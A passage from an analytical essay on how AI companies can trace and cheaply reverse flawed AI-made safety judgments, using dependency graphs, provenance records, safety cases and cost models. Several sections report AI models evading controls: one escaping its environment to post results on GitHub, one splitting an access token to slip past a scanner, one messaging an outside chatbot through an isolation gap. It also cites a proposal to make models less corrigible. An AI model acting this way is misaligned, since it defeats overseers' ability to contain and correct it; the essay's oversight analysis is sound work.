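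The arrangement of the links mattered more than their number. The volunteers' spreadsheet program had a slightly higher density of direct links than its commercial counterpart (1.6% of possible links, compared with 1.4%), but its propagation cost was much lower (24%, compared with 54%). A company that counted how many tools used each grader could therefore misjudge which grader would be hardest to replace.

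However, propagation cost is a poor measure of growth. MacCormack and colleagues note that in every program they have analysed, it tends to stay constant or fall as the program gets bigger, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of links. The same thing happens in the grader example. Between week 3 and week 13, the graph grows from two items to seven, counting the grader, and propagation cost falls from 75% to 45%, although reversal now takes more than seven times as much work.

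The measure also averages over all the parts, weighting a large training run and a one-page policy equally. It is useful for comparing two ways of organising a company's safety tools, but the cost sum is better for a particular judgment.

### A model of growth

To predict the number of dependents, a company needs to assume something about where new ones come from. The simplest assumption is that people build on whatever is already in use. Suppose each dependent in use gains *b* new dependents a month on average, and the company retires a fraction *r* of them each month. The number in use, N, then changes at the rate dN/dt = (b − r)N, so a starting number N₀ becomes N₀ × exp((b − r)t) after *t* months.

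With b = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the net growth rate is 0.3 a month, so the number of dependents doubles about every 2.3 months (ln 2 / 0.3). If nobody notices the flaw for six months, there will be about six dependents for each original one (exp(1.8)). If someone finds it after three months, there will be about 2.5.

Those six include only the dependents still in use. For each dependent at the start, about nine will have existed over the six months, including the original, and the company will have retired roughly three of them. As with run A, retired dependents may already have passed on the flaw, so the number in use understates how much there is to trace.

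Managers could estimate both rates from a dated graph. If 40 dependents were in use at the start of a month, and people added 20 and retired eight during it, then b is about 0.5 and r about 0.2. Small errors in these estimates greatly change the projected growth. Over six months, the number of dependents grows by a factor of 3.3 if b is really 0.4, and by a factor of 11 if it is 0.6. An estimate of b from one month's figures at one company could easily be off by 0.1.

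Growth could also level off, as it does at about 60 dependents in the previous section's example, where new projects build on the judgment itself at a steady pace. In the exponential model, new projects build on earlier dependents, so each addition leads to more. A dated graph can show which is happening, because most arrows come from the judgment in the first case and from its dependents in the second.

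Exponential growth cannot continue for long, since a company has only so many teams and processors. The model counts a policy and a training run equally, although run C alone makes up more than half the cost in the worked case. An item that rests on two dependents, as B does, may be counted twice. When there are only a few dependents, chance matters more than the average rate, so the model is of little use for a grader approved last week. Its main use is to show how strongly the final number depends on the detection lag. Nobody has measured b or r for AI-made safety judgments, and the values here are only illustrations.

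### What a software map found

In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that Java programs use to log their activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Google's open-source team already had software for tracing which packages depend on which, so Google (2021) could publish a map of the affected packages within about a week.

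The team found that 35,863 packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, had at least one version that depended on the affected code. That is more than 8% of the collection. For security warnings about packages in this collection, the average share of packages affected is 2%, and the median is below 0.1%.

Only about 7,000 of the affected packages used Log4j directly. The rest got it through other packages. For most of the affected packages, Log4j was five levels down the dependency chain, and for some it was nine. A list of direct users would have left out about four-fifths of the affected packages.

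This depth made the repair slow as well as large. A maintainer five levels up often had to wait for somebody lower down to release a corrected package. Java packages also commonly specify an exact version of each dependency, so a correction doesn't spread until people update the version numbers by hand. In some other programming communities, packages accept any recent version, so corrections spread when someone next builds the program, and new faults can too.

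Maintainers had fixed 4,620 packages, about 13%, in less than a week, which Google considered an enormous effort. But across all the earlier critical warnings the team examined, only 48% of the affected packages had ever released a fix.

Google later added an editor's note explaining that the official description of the flaw had originally listed two components of Log4j, and a correction reduced this to one. By 19 December, the count for that component alone was a little over 17,000 packages, about 4% of the collection, and a quarter of them had fixes. The total fell by about half because the description of the flaw became more precise, not because the team had made a mistake in tracing dependencies. A company that finds a fault in its honesty grader could similarly overestimate the damage if it treats every score as suspect when only scores for long answers are wrong.

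Either count is an upper limit on the harm, since a package can include Log4j and never use the dangerous feature. Software dependencies are also unusually easy to map, because a Java package won't work unless it lists the packages it needs. A training run doesn't need a record of who approved its data in order to work.

### What a map of models found

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to download and adapt. Developers can record on the site that they made a model from an earlier one, for example by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. The researchers used these records to link parent models to their descendants.

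One family, starting from IBM's Granite 3.1 model, had 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 had 18 children, but only two of them had children of their own. Many of the families in the study were broad and shallow like this, with most models only a step or two from the original. A few had lines of descent nearly 40 generations long.

People seem to mostly use models near the top of the trees. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, attributes 7% of downloads to models adapted two or more times. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but a rarely downloaded model can still matter if a developer uses it to write training data for a popular one.

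The ten largest families grew in S-curves, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. An exponential fits only the early part of such a curve, so a company that extended it would predict far too many dependents. However, a family may level off because developers have moved on to a newer model from the same company. If the newer model learned from the older one's outputs, the flaw is still spreading, but in a family shown as separate on the map.

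Laufer and colleagues count only the connections that developers recorded, and they treat models of different sizes as unrelated even when one company released them together. The arrows in their graph show where a model's weights came from, but not which grader rewarded the model, which filter selected its data or which evaluation was used to approve its release. Most AI-made safety judgments would spread through these missing connections.

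The study also suggests that indirect dependents, which are the hardest to find by asking around, tend to have the least documentation. Hugging Face models can have a *model card*, a page that describes what the model is for and how it was made. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had cards that included a phrase such as "automatically generated".

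### Storing reasons with conclusions

Computer scientists worked on a small version of this problem in the 1970s. A program may draw hundreds of conclusions from its assumptions before finding that one assumption is false. It can start again, which discards the sound conclusions too, or it can work out which ones to withdraw. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system* that takes the second approach. It stores each conclusion with its reasons. When a reason fails, the system withdraws every conclusion that relied on it, directly or through other conclusions, unless that conclusion still has another good reason.

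De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, proposed a faster method, which labels each conclusion in advance with every set of assumptions sufficient to support it. In one of his examples, assumption A leads to b, assumption C leads to d, and A and C together lead to e. If b and d turn out to contradict each other, A and C can't both hold, and e loses its support because it needed both. But b still holds if A is true, and d still holds if C is true. De Kleer says the fundamental difficulty without such labels is the amount of computation needed to find which conclusions a contradiction affects.

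The labels record alternative sources of support, which a plain dependency graph leaves out. Suppose the company's release policy, P, relies on evaluation E but would be equally well supported by a separate honesty test that people had graded. The policy's label then contains both alternatives, and the policy remains justified if either is sound. Run B has no such alternative, because it used A's weights and F's examples, and both trace back to the grader. A plain graph has arrows into both P and B but doesn't show this difference. With labels, the company can see that it needs to repair B but can leave P in force while it corrects the evaluation.

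Stored reasons also help a program find which choice to undo. When a simple search program reaches a dead end, it undoes its most recent choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the problem. De Kleer gives a small puzzle in which trying every combination takes 24 demanding calculations and this kind of backtracking takes 14, eight of which were easy to avoid. With a record of reasons, a program can go straight back to a choice that contributed to the dead end. A company that responds to a bad model by restoring its latest checkpoint is acting much like the simple search program, and may have to go back several times.

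The method works partly because of conditions that an AI company can't easily meet. A truth maintenance system can withdraw a conclusion just by changing its label, but a trained model still needs repair. The labels can also become very long when conclusions have many alternative supports.

The system also works only if the rest of the program reports everything to it. De Kleer attributes some problems with earlier systems to programs that used stored conclusions to make decisions without reporting those decisions, so he wanted every such decision to go through the system. In a company, this would mean that nobody could use the grader's scores without recording why. Software can partly enforce this by refusing requests that don't name a project, but it can't record that a manager read the scores in a meeting and felt reassured.

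### Provenance records and bills of materials

Most of the arrows would have to come from records that people and programs make as they work. A *provenance record* logs the data, models, graders and decisions that went into making something. Software companies already keep one kind, the *software bill of materials*, which lists a program's components. An *AI bill of materials* also lists items such as datasets, base models and documentation.

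A bill of materials lists what went into an item, so to find the dependents of a dataset, a company has to search every bill for that dataset. Any item without a bill won't appear. *AIBoMGen* (2026) mentions the discovery of child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, an open dataset. After such a discovery, developers need to know quickly which of their models were trained on the data.

Public records are not yet good enough to map and measure the growth of dependents. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) looked at nearly three million Hugging Face models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran a free tool that collects the information on each model's page and arranges it as a bill of materials, then measured how many of the fields contained anything.

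Every bill had the required fields, but those cover only the basic structure and the model's identity. Information about limitations, intended use and safety risks was often weak or missing. The test was also lenient for tracing dependents, because it measured whether a field had content, not whether the content was true. Companies may keep much better records in private, but the study can't show whether they do.

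Some newer tools write the bill automatically, so it doesn't depend on developers' memories. AIBoMGen, for example, creates a bill for every training job as the job runs. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) argues for using cryptography to tie the bill to the exact data. One way is to store a *hash*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A company can then prove which dataset it used without publishing it.

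According to *TAIBOM* (2025), ordinary tools that track a model's development record its history but don't enforce checks throughout the process that the history is genuine. Those checks matter most when records pass between companies, or when an AI agent writes the records and might have a reason to falsify them. A company tracing its own mistake will probably encounter missing records more often than forged ones.

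Even a perfect bill of materials leaves out the judgment that allowed each ingredient to be used. It might prove that run B used a certain dataset without recording that engineers trusted the dataset because filter F had approved it. If F turns out to be faulty, searching the record for F won't find run B. To be useful for reversals, the record would need another field for each ingredient, naming that judgment. Wallich and Douglas's debt cards come closer to this, but people have to fill them in. It may be best to generate the list of ingredients automatically and ask people only for the reasons each was used.

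### Dynamic safety cases

Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants already write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones and attaches test results or analyses to each, so it records many of the links that a bill of materials leaves out. A developer with a safety case could look up the honesty grader and see which claims depended on it.

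In practice, dependencies can be hard to trace. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a safety case as a complex web of requirements, arguments, evidence and design information in which one change can have a "ripple effect". Standards require engineers to update the case after a change but give little advice on how, and people have to search poorly structured documents for the consequences.

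Safety cases also typically certify a system as it was at design time, although systems then change in operation (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023, *Dynamic Assurance Cases*). A *dynamic safety case* is supposed to change along with the system. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed the idea with an example from aviation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects measurements of a system's safety in use to the relevant parts of the case.

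For the honesty grader, such a case might include the claim that no more than 1% of the released model's answers are misleading, with the evaluation as evidence. If a sample of real conversations then showed that 3% were misleading, the case would flag the claim, and staff could trace it back through the evaluation to the grader. A dynamic case could therefore list the dependents and, unlike a bill of materials, also shorten the detection lag.

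It would do so only if the company scored those conversations without the grader. Work on dynamic cases is also still developing, and the system failures in the aviation example are much easier to recognise than a misleading answer.

### Finding dependents that nobody recorded

Every method so far would miss the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues describe, such as the team that takes scores from a log. One way to find them is to look for things that change together. MacCormack and colleagues mention studies that inferred connections between software files from how often programmers changed them at the same time. If a team adjusts its alarm threshold after every update to the grader, the team probably depends on the grader. This method requires a good history of changes, and it can wrongly suggest a dependence when two things change together because both depend on something else.

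A better test is to alter the input deliberately and see which results change. Engineers copy the company's systems, add five points to every score from the grader, and run everything on the same data. They also run the copy twice without the change to learn how much the results vary by chance. Suppose an evaluation passes 800 of 1,000 answers, and repeated runs differ by about five answers. If it passes 840 with the altered scores, it almost certainly depends on the grader, even if its documentation doesn't list that dependency. Redwood Research's suggested check for rare training errors works on the same principle.

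Using a copy matters because some dependents are safety tools, and engineers who altered the live scores might unknowingly switch off a monitor. But the copy has to include the undeclared consumers, and a company may leave out a team's project that it doesn't know about. Logs of which programs request the grader's scores or open its files would help find these consumers, even if the logs don't show how the programs use the data.

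The size of the change also matters. If a model scores 90 and the pass mark is 80, moving the score five points up or down doesn't change the release decision. Engineers could repeat the test with larger changes, or with one that resembles the suspected flaw, such as adding points only to long answers. A result that stays the same under one change could still depend on the grader in other ways.

The method is weakest for the most expensive dependents. Nobody is likely to repeat a large training run just to see whether it depends on the grader, though training a small model in the same way might give a rough answer. Policies are even harder to test, because the people who wrote them can't forget the original scores and decide again, so the company would probably learn more by interviewing them.

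Sometimes a flaw can be traced by the unusual outputs it produces, as with OpenAI's goblins. A preference for long answers would be much harder to trace, because a model might write at length for many other reasons.

Comparing two methods can give a rough idea of how many dependents both have missed. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish are in the next. Suppose the company's records list 30 dependents of the grader and the tests with altered scores find 20, of which 15 are also in the records. The tests found half of the recorded dependents, so if they find unrecorded ones equally often, their 20 should be about half of the total. That suggests about 40 dependents. The company has identified 35, so both methods have missed about five.

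The estimate assumes that recorded dependents are no easier to find by testing than unrecorded ones. The recorded ones probably are easier to find, because engineers know to include them in the copy, while both methods are likely to miss an informal spreadsheet. If so, the true number is higher than 40. A manager should treat the estimate as a minimum, and should worry more if the two lists hardly overlap than if either one is short.

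## What keeps a judgment cheap to reverse, and when is that worth paying for?

A company can make a safety judgment easier to reverse before it knows whether it will need to. It can slow the rate at which later work builds on the judgment, keep the materials needed to repair it, look for flaws sooner, or have a replacement ready. All of this takes money or time, and much of it brings no return if the judgment turns out to be right.

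### Slowing the growth of dependents

A *waiting period* stops other teams from building on a judgment until people have had time to look for flaws. If they find one, there is little to redo. Anthropic has adopted a similar rule for new models. In an essay quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei promises that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on improving future models' abilities. He argues that even this delay keeps a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives researchers more time to study it. But the promise covers only research on abilities, so the new model could still grade safety tests or approve datasets from its first day.

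A two-week waiting period can be long enough to catch an error if somebody checks the judgment during it. Redwood Research estimates that one person could have found the larger of Anthropic's chain-of-thought errors in a few hours. If nobody checks, the same later work will build on the judgment, only two weeks later.

The wait also has to start before a result becomes public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told its model to report results only on the company's Slack. The model found a way out of its closed environment and posted its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one of the six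 while another company was evaluating that model. The method worked, so nobody had to undo the later work, but a flawed result could have spread the same way.

Companies can also limit how much later work depends on a safety judgment by widening access to a model gradually. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before entering the next stage. Once staff can use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before allowing that, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour, partly by replaying records of past coding work. Before public release, outsiders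 test the most capable models, and OpenAI reviews the warnings its monitors raised during staff use.

An episode OpenAI described in July 2026 shows the benefit of rolling out a model slowly. The company had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, but its existing tests had not revealed how persistently the model would get around restrictions. In one task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows whole sessions, and then restored limited access. The pause was probably manageable because few people had come to rely on the model. This was a failure of OpenAI's testing and not clearly of an AI-made safety judgment, but the same approach would limit the damage from a flawed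 AI-made judgment.

An *expiry date* on a judgment takes effect later. Once it passes, nobody may start new work that relies on the judgment until someone has rechecked it. The time before expiry matters a great deal if dependent work multiplies, because doubling that time then allows more than twice the growth.

OpenAI has review dates, which are weaker than expiry dates because a judgment doesn't lapse when nobody reviews it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company has committed under EU rules to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations raise the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and, for some risks, to models in internal use, so a grader used only to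 train other models would probably fall outside it.

It is often better to tie a review to events, as the second commitment does, than to a fixed date. According to eWeek, OpenAI considers its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Nobody could have known in 2023 what review date to set. Renewal can also become a formality, especially if the AI system that approved a grader also renews it.

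### Keeping what a repair needs

Redoing work is much harder if nobody kept the materials. Engineers should save a checkpoint just before a new grader, filter or dataset comes into use.

To correct a bad filter's selection, a company also needs the documents the filter rejected. Storing them is cheap. Ten trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes each, fill 40 terabytes, which would cost about $1,000 a month in ordinary cloud storage. But the company may have stronger reasons than cost to delete them. A filter for dangerous chemistry collects the texts the company would least want stolen, and privacy law may require the company to erase personal data.

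Good records make rechecking easier too. To test its new monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The reruns weren't exact, because the model's choices vary at random and OpenAI couldn't perfectly reconstruct the original conditions.

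With a *replaceable grader*, switching takes less work because all teams request scores through a single interface that numbers each version, keeps old versions available and logs who makes each request. Engineers can also store the reason for a threshold with its value. In an earlier example, correcting the grader set off false alarms because a monitor's threshold stayed at 60. If engineers had set that threshold by a written rule, such as requiring 99% of known honest answers to pass, a program could have recalculated it for the corrected grader in minutes.

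### A second method and a ready alternative

An independent second method mainly shortens the time it takes to detect a flaw. For the honesty grader, people might read 200 random answers a month and compare their verdicts with its scores. If the two start to disagree, one of them is wrong, and the company can find out which before much more work depends on the grader. Some later work will also have support from both methods, so it may need only a recheck if the grader fails.

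OpenAI has begun to let outsiders do some of this work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with four organisations, which can receive access to checkpoints, source code and training data. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and will choose its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers.

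OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. These publishing restrictions matter a lot for public trust but less for how hard a flawed judgment is to reverse, since OpenAI can fix a flaw that it hears about privately.

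A *prepared alternative* makes a judgment easier to reverse in another way, by shortening the time a company spends without whatever it has withdrawn. Forethought calls such preparations "transition infrastructure" and says that, for a model's behaviour, they could include writing an alternative spec, consulting the people who would have to agree to it, building the training data and tests in advance, trying the new behaviour on a smaller internal model, and perhaps releasing that model to a limited public. For the honesty grader, the equivalent would be another grader that engineers had already tested and a release policy that didn't depend on either grader. Someone has to keep these alternatives up to date, and most will never be used.

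### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that any frontier reinforcement learning run should continue only with structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

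*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. A different team member writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

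*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), another Chinese report, describes the guideline most relevant to reversal. The training process should make it easy to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, so that staff can remove the effects of its outputs if necessary. This resembles a provenance record that lists dependents, but it tracks models rather than judgments. A release policy based on a faulty test wouldn't appear in it unless a misaligned model had helped produce the test. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in late September, so it is too early to know how well they work.

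### The value of waiting

In the 1970s, economists worked out why an action that is hard to undo calls for extra caution, even from someone who doesn't mind risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves both choices open until people know more about the area's value. Simply comparing expected benefits ignores the advantage of being able to act on that knowledge, an advantage economists call *option value*. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result, showing that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible action too often.

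*Investment Under Uncertainty* (Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, 1994) gives the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and has no resale value. It makes one product a year, which sells for $200 now. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, then stay there forever. At an interest rate of 10%, an endless yearly income that starts immediately is worth 11 times the annual amount. The average price is always $200, so building now is worth 11 × 200 − 1,600, or $600, and looks worthwhile on a simple comparison of income and cost.

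But a company that waits a year can see whether the price rises and build only if it does. It then gains 11 × 300 − 1,600, or $1,700. The price has a 50% chance of rising, and the gain comes a year later, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 1,700 / 1.1, or about $773. That is $173 more than building now, even though the company gives up the first year's sales.

Building on an AI-made safety judgment is similar, with two differences. First, the company can undo the work at some cost, so waiting is worth less than if the work were permanent. Second, the company may have to pay for a check to learn anything about its grader, whereas the factory owner learns the price just by waiting.

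### When a check pays

Suppose the honesty grader has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the company builds on it and discovers the flaw late, reversal takes 76 units, the total for all six dependents in the earlier example. A check adds 4 units of delay and finds 70% of flaws. If it finds one, the company corrects the grader before building anything on it, which takes negligible effort.

If the company builds at once, its expected loss is 0.1 × 76, or 7.6. If it checks first, it loses 4 to the delay and still has a 3% chance of a flaw that the check missed, so its expected loss is 4 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 76, or about 6.3. Checking first is better as long as the loss from the delay is less than 0.1 × 0.7 × 76, or about 5.3. If the chance of a flaw is only 5%, the check reduces the expected loss from flaws by about 2.7, which is less than the 4 lost to the delay. The two options are equal when the chance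 is about 7.5%.

The calculation won't settle close cases, because nobody could tell whether a newly approved grader had a 10% or a 5% chance of being flawed. It is more useful for showing what the answer depends on, such as the quality of the check. For example, a second grader that shared most of the first one's biases and found only 20% of flaws would save 1.5 units, far less than the loss from the delay.

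Some checks are so cheap that the exact probability of an error hardly matters. Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic would have needed a couple of person-weeks to set up a process that caught faulty training environments fairly reliably before use. Two 40-hour weeks cost $12,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, or 1.2 units at $10,000 per unit, as before. If there were a 10% chance of an error that would cost 76 units to reverse, the process would pay for itself even if it caught only one such error in six.

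The same check is also worth less the longer the company waits to do it, because finding a flaw can't save work already done. The table is based on the same 10% chance, 70% success rate and delay of 4, and on the assumption that a flaw the check misses is discovered only after run C.

| When the company checks | Cost to reverse at that point | Expected saving from the check |
|---|---|---|
| Before building anything | 0 | 5.3 |
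| Week 7, before run B | 13 | 4.4 |
| Week 11, before run C | 36 | 2.8 |

A check is barely worthwhile just before run B and not worthwhile just before run C, even though run C is the most expensive item and seems to deserve the most care. Checking just before run C would make sense if the check were quicker or the grader had begun to look suspicious.

Making reversal cheaper can replace a check. If saved data and a replaceable grader halved the cost of late reversal to 38 units, building immediately would cost 3.8 on average, and a check would save only 2.7. The company could then reasonably skip the check and move faster. It shouldn't add the savings from cheaper reversal to those from a check, because they overlap. Halving the cost of reversal saves 3.8 units without a check but only 1.1 with one.

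All these figures leave out the harm a flaw does until it is fixed, such as misleading answers to users. Suppose this harm adds another 100 units. The average loss is then 17.6 units for building at once and about 9.3 for checking first, which makes the case for checking much stronger. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 5%, checking is worthwhile once the harm exceeds about 38 units. A company that counts only its own repairs will therefore skip some checks that would be worthwhile overall.

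### Objections

Delay can make people less safe. Suppose an AI system has correctly judged that a new monitor catches more dishonest answers than the old one. While the company checks that judgment, users have only the old monitor. If this does 2 units of harm, the total downside of the check is 6 units, which is more than the 5.3 it saves. The company can often avoid this delay in protection by running both monitors and letting either raise an alarm. Users get the extra protection immediately, and there is little to undo as long as nobody retires the old monitor or trains a model on the new one's output.

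*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors who don't wait. If lost sales raise the cost of a delay from 4 units to 10, the check in the example is no longer worthwhile for the company, however much it would save the public. OpenAI wants developers to adopt the same rules, so that each knows what its rivals have to do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) also calls for governments to change the incentives and help with monitoring and coordination.

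This objection applies only to practices that take time. Keeping rejected data, numbering a grader's versions and recording who uses it cause very little delay. Developers have also accepted some delay on their own. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei's essay lists steps Anthropic has taken unilaterally. These cases show that a company can accept a delay of less than two weeks, but not that it could accept one for every judgment.

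One objection is that most judgments are right and people need to build on them. In the example, nine graders out of ten are sound, and the company delays all ten to catch problems with one. The calculation already includes that delay. Once the grader has passed the first check, however, the chance that it is flawed falls from 10% to about 3.2% (0.03 / 0.93). A second check, equally good and fully independent, would save only 1.7 units, so the company should stop checking and go ahead. If it treats a judgment as provisional forever, teams may waste effort on substitutes of their own.

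Making bad judgments easier to withdraw can also make it easier to withdraw good ones. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Similarly, a company with a backup release policy could switch to it because its honesty test was flawed, but it could also switch simply because its next model had failed the test.

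Forethought's main candidate for advance preparation is ensuring that developers can make models less *corrigible*, or less willing to accept human control and correction, if it becomes better for the models to act on their own view of what is good. Forethought admits that others dispute this, and people who disagree would want that change to stay difficult.

A company can reduce this risk by making a change easy to carry out but hard to authorise, and by requiring stronger evidence to relax a safeguard than to tighten one. OpenAI's guideline on vetoes has this effect for training runs, because one reviewer can stop a run but every reviewer must accept it before it continues. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives less protection. An internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

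Such rules work only if people can tell which change is looser. A corrected honesty grader would be stricter about long answers and might be more lenient about short ones. The company would have to decide which grader was more accurate, using evidence that came from neither.
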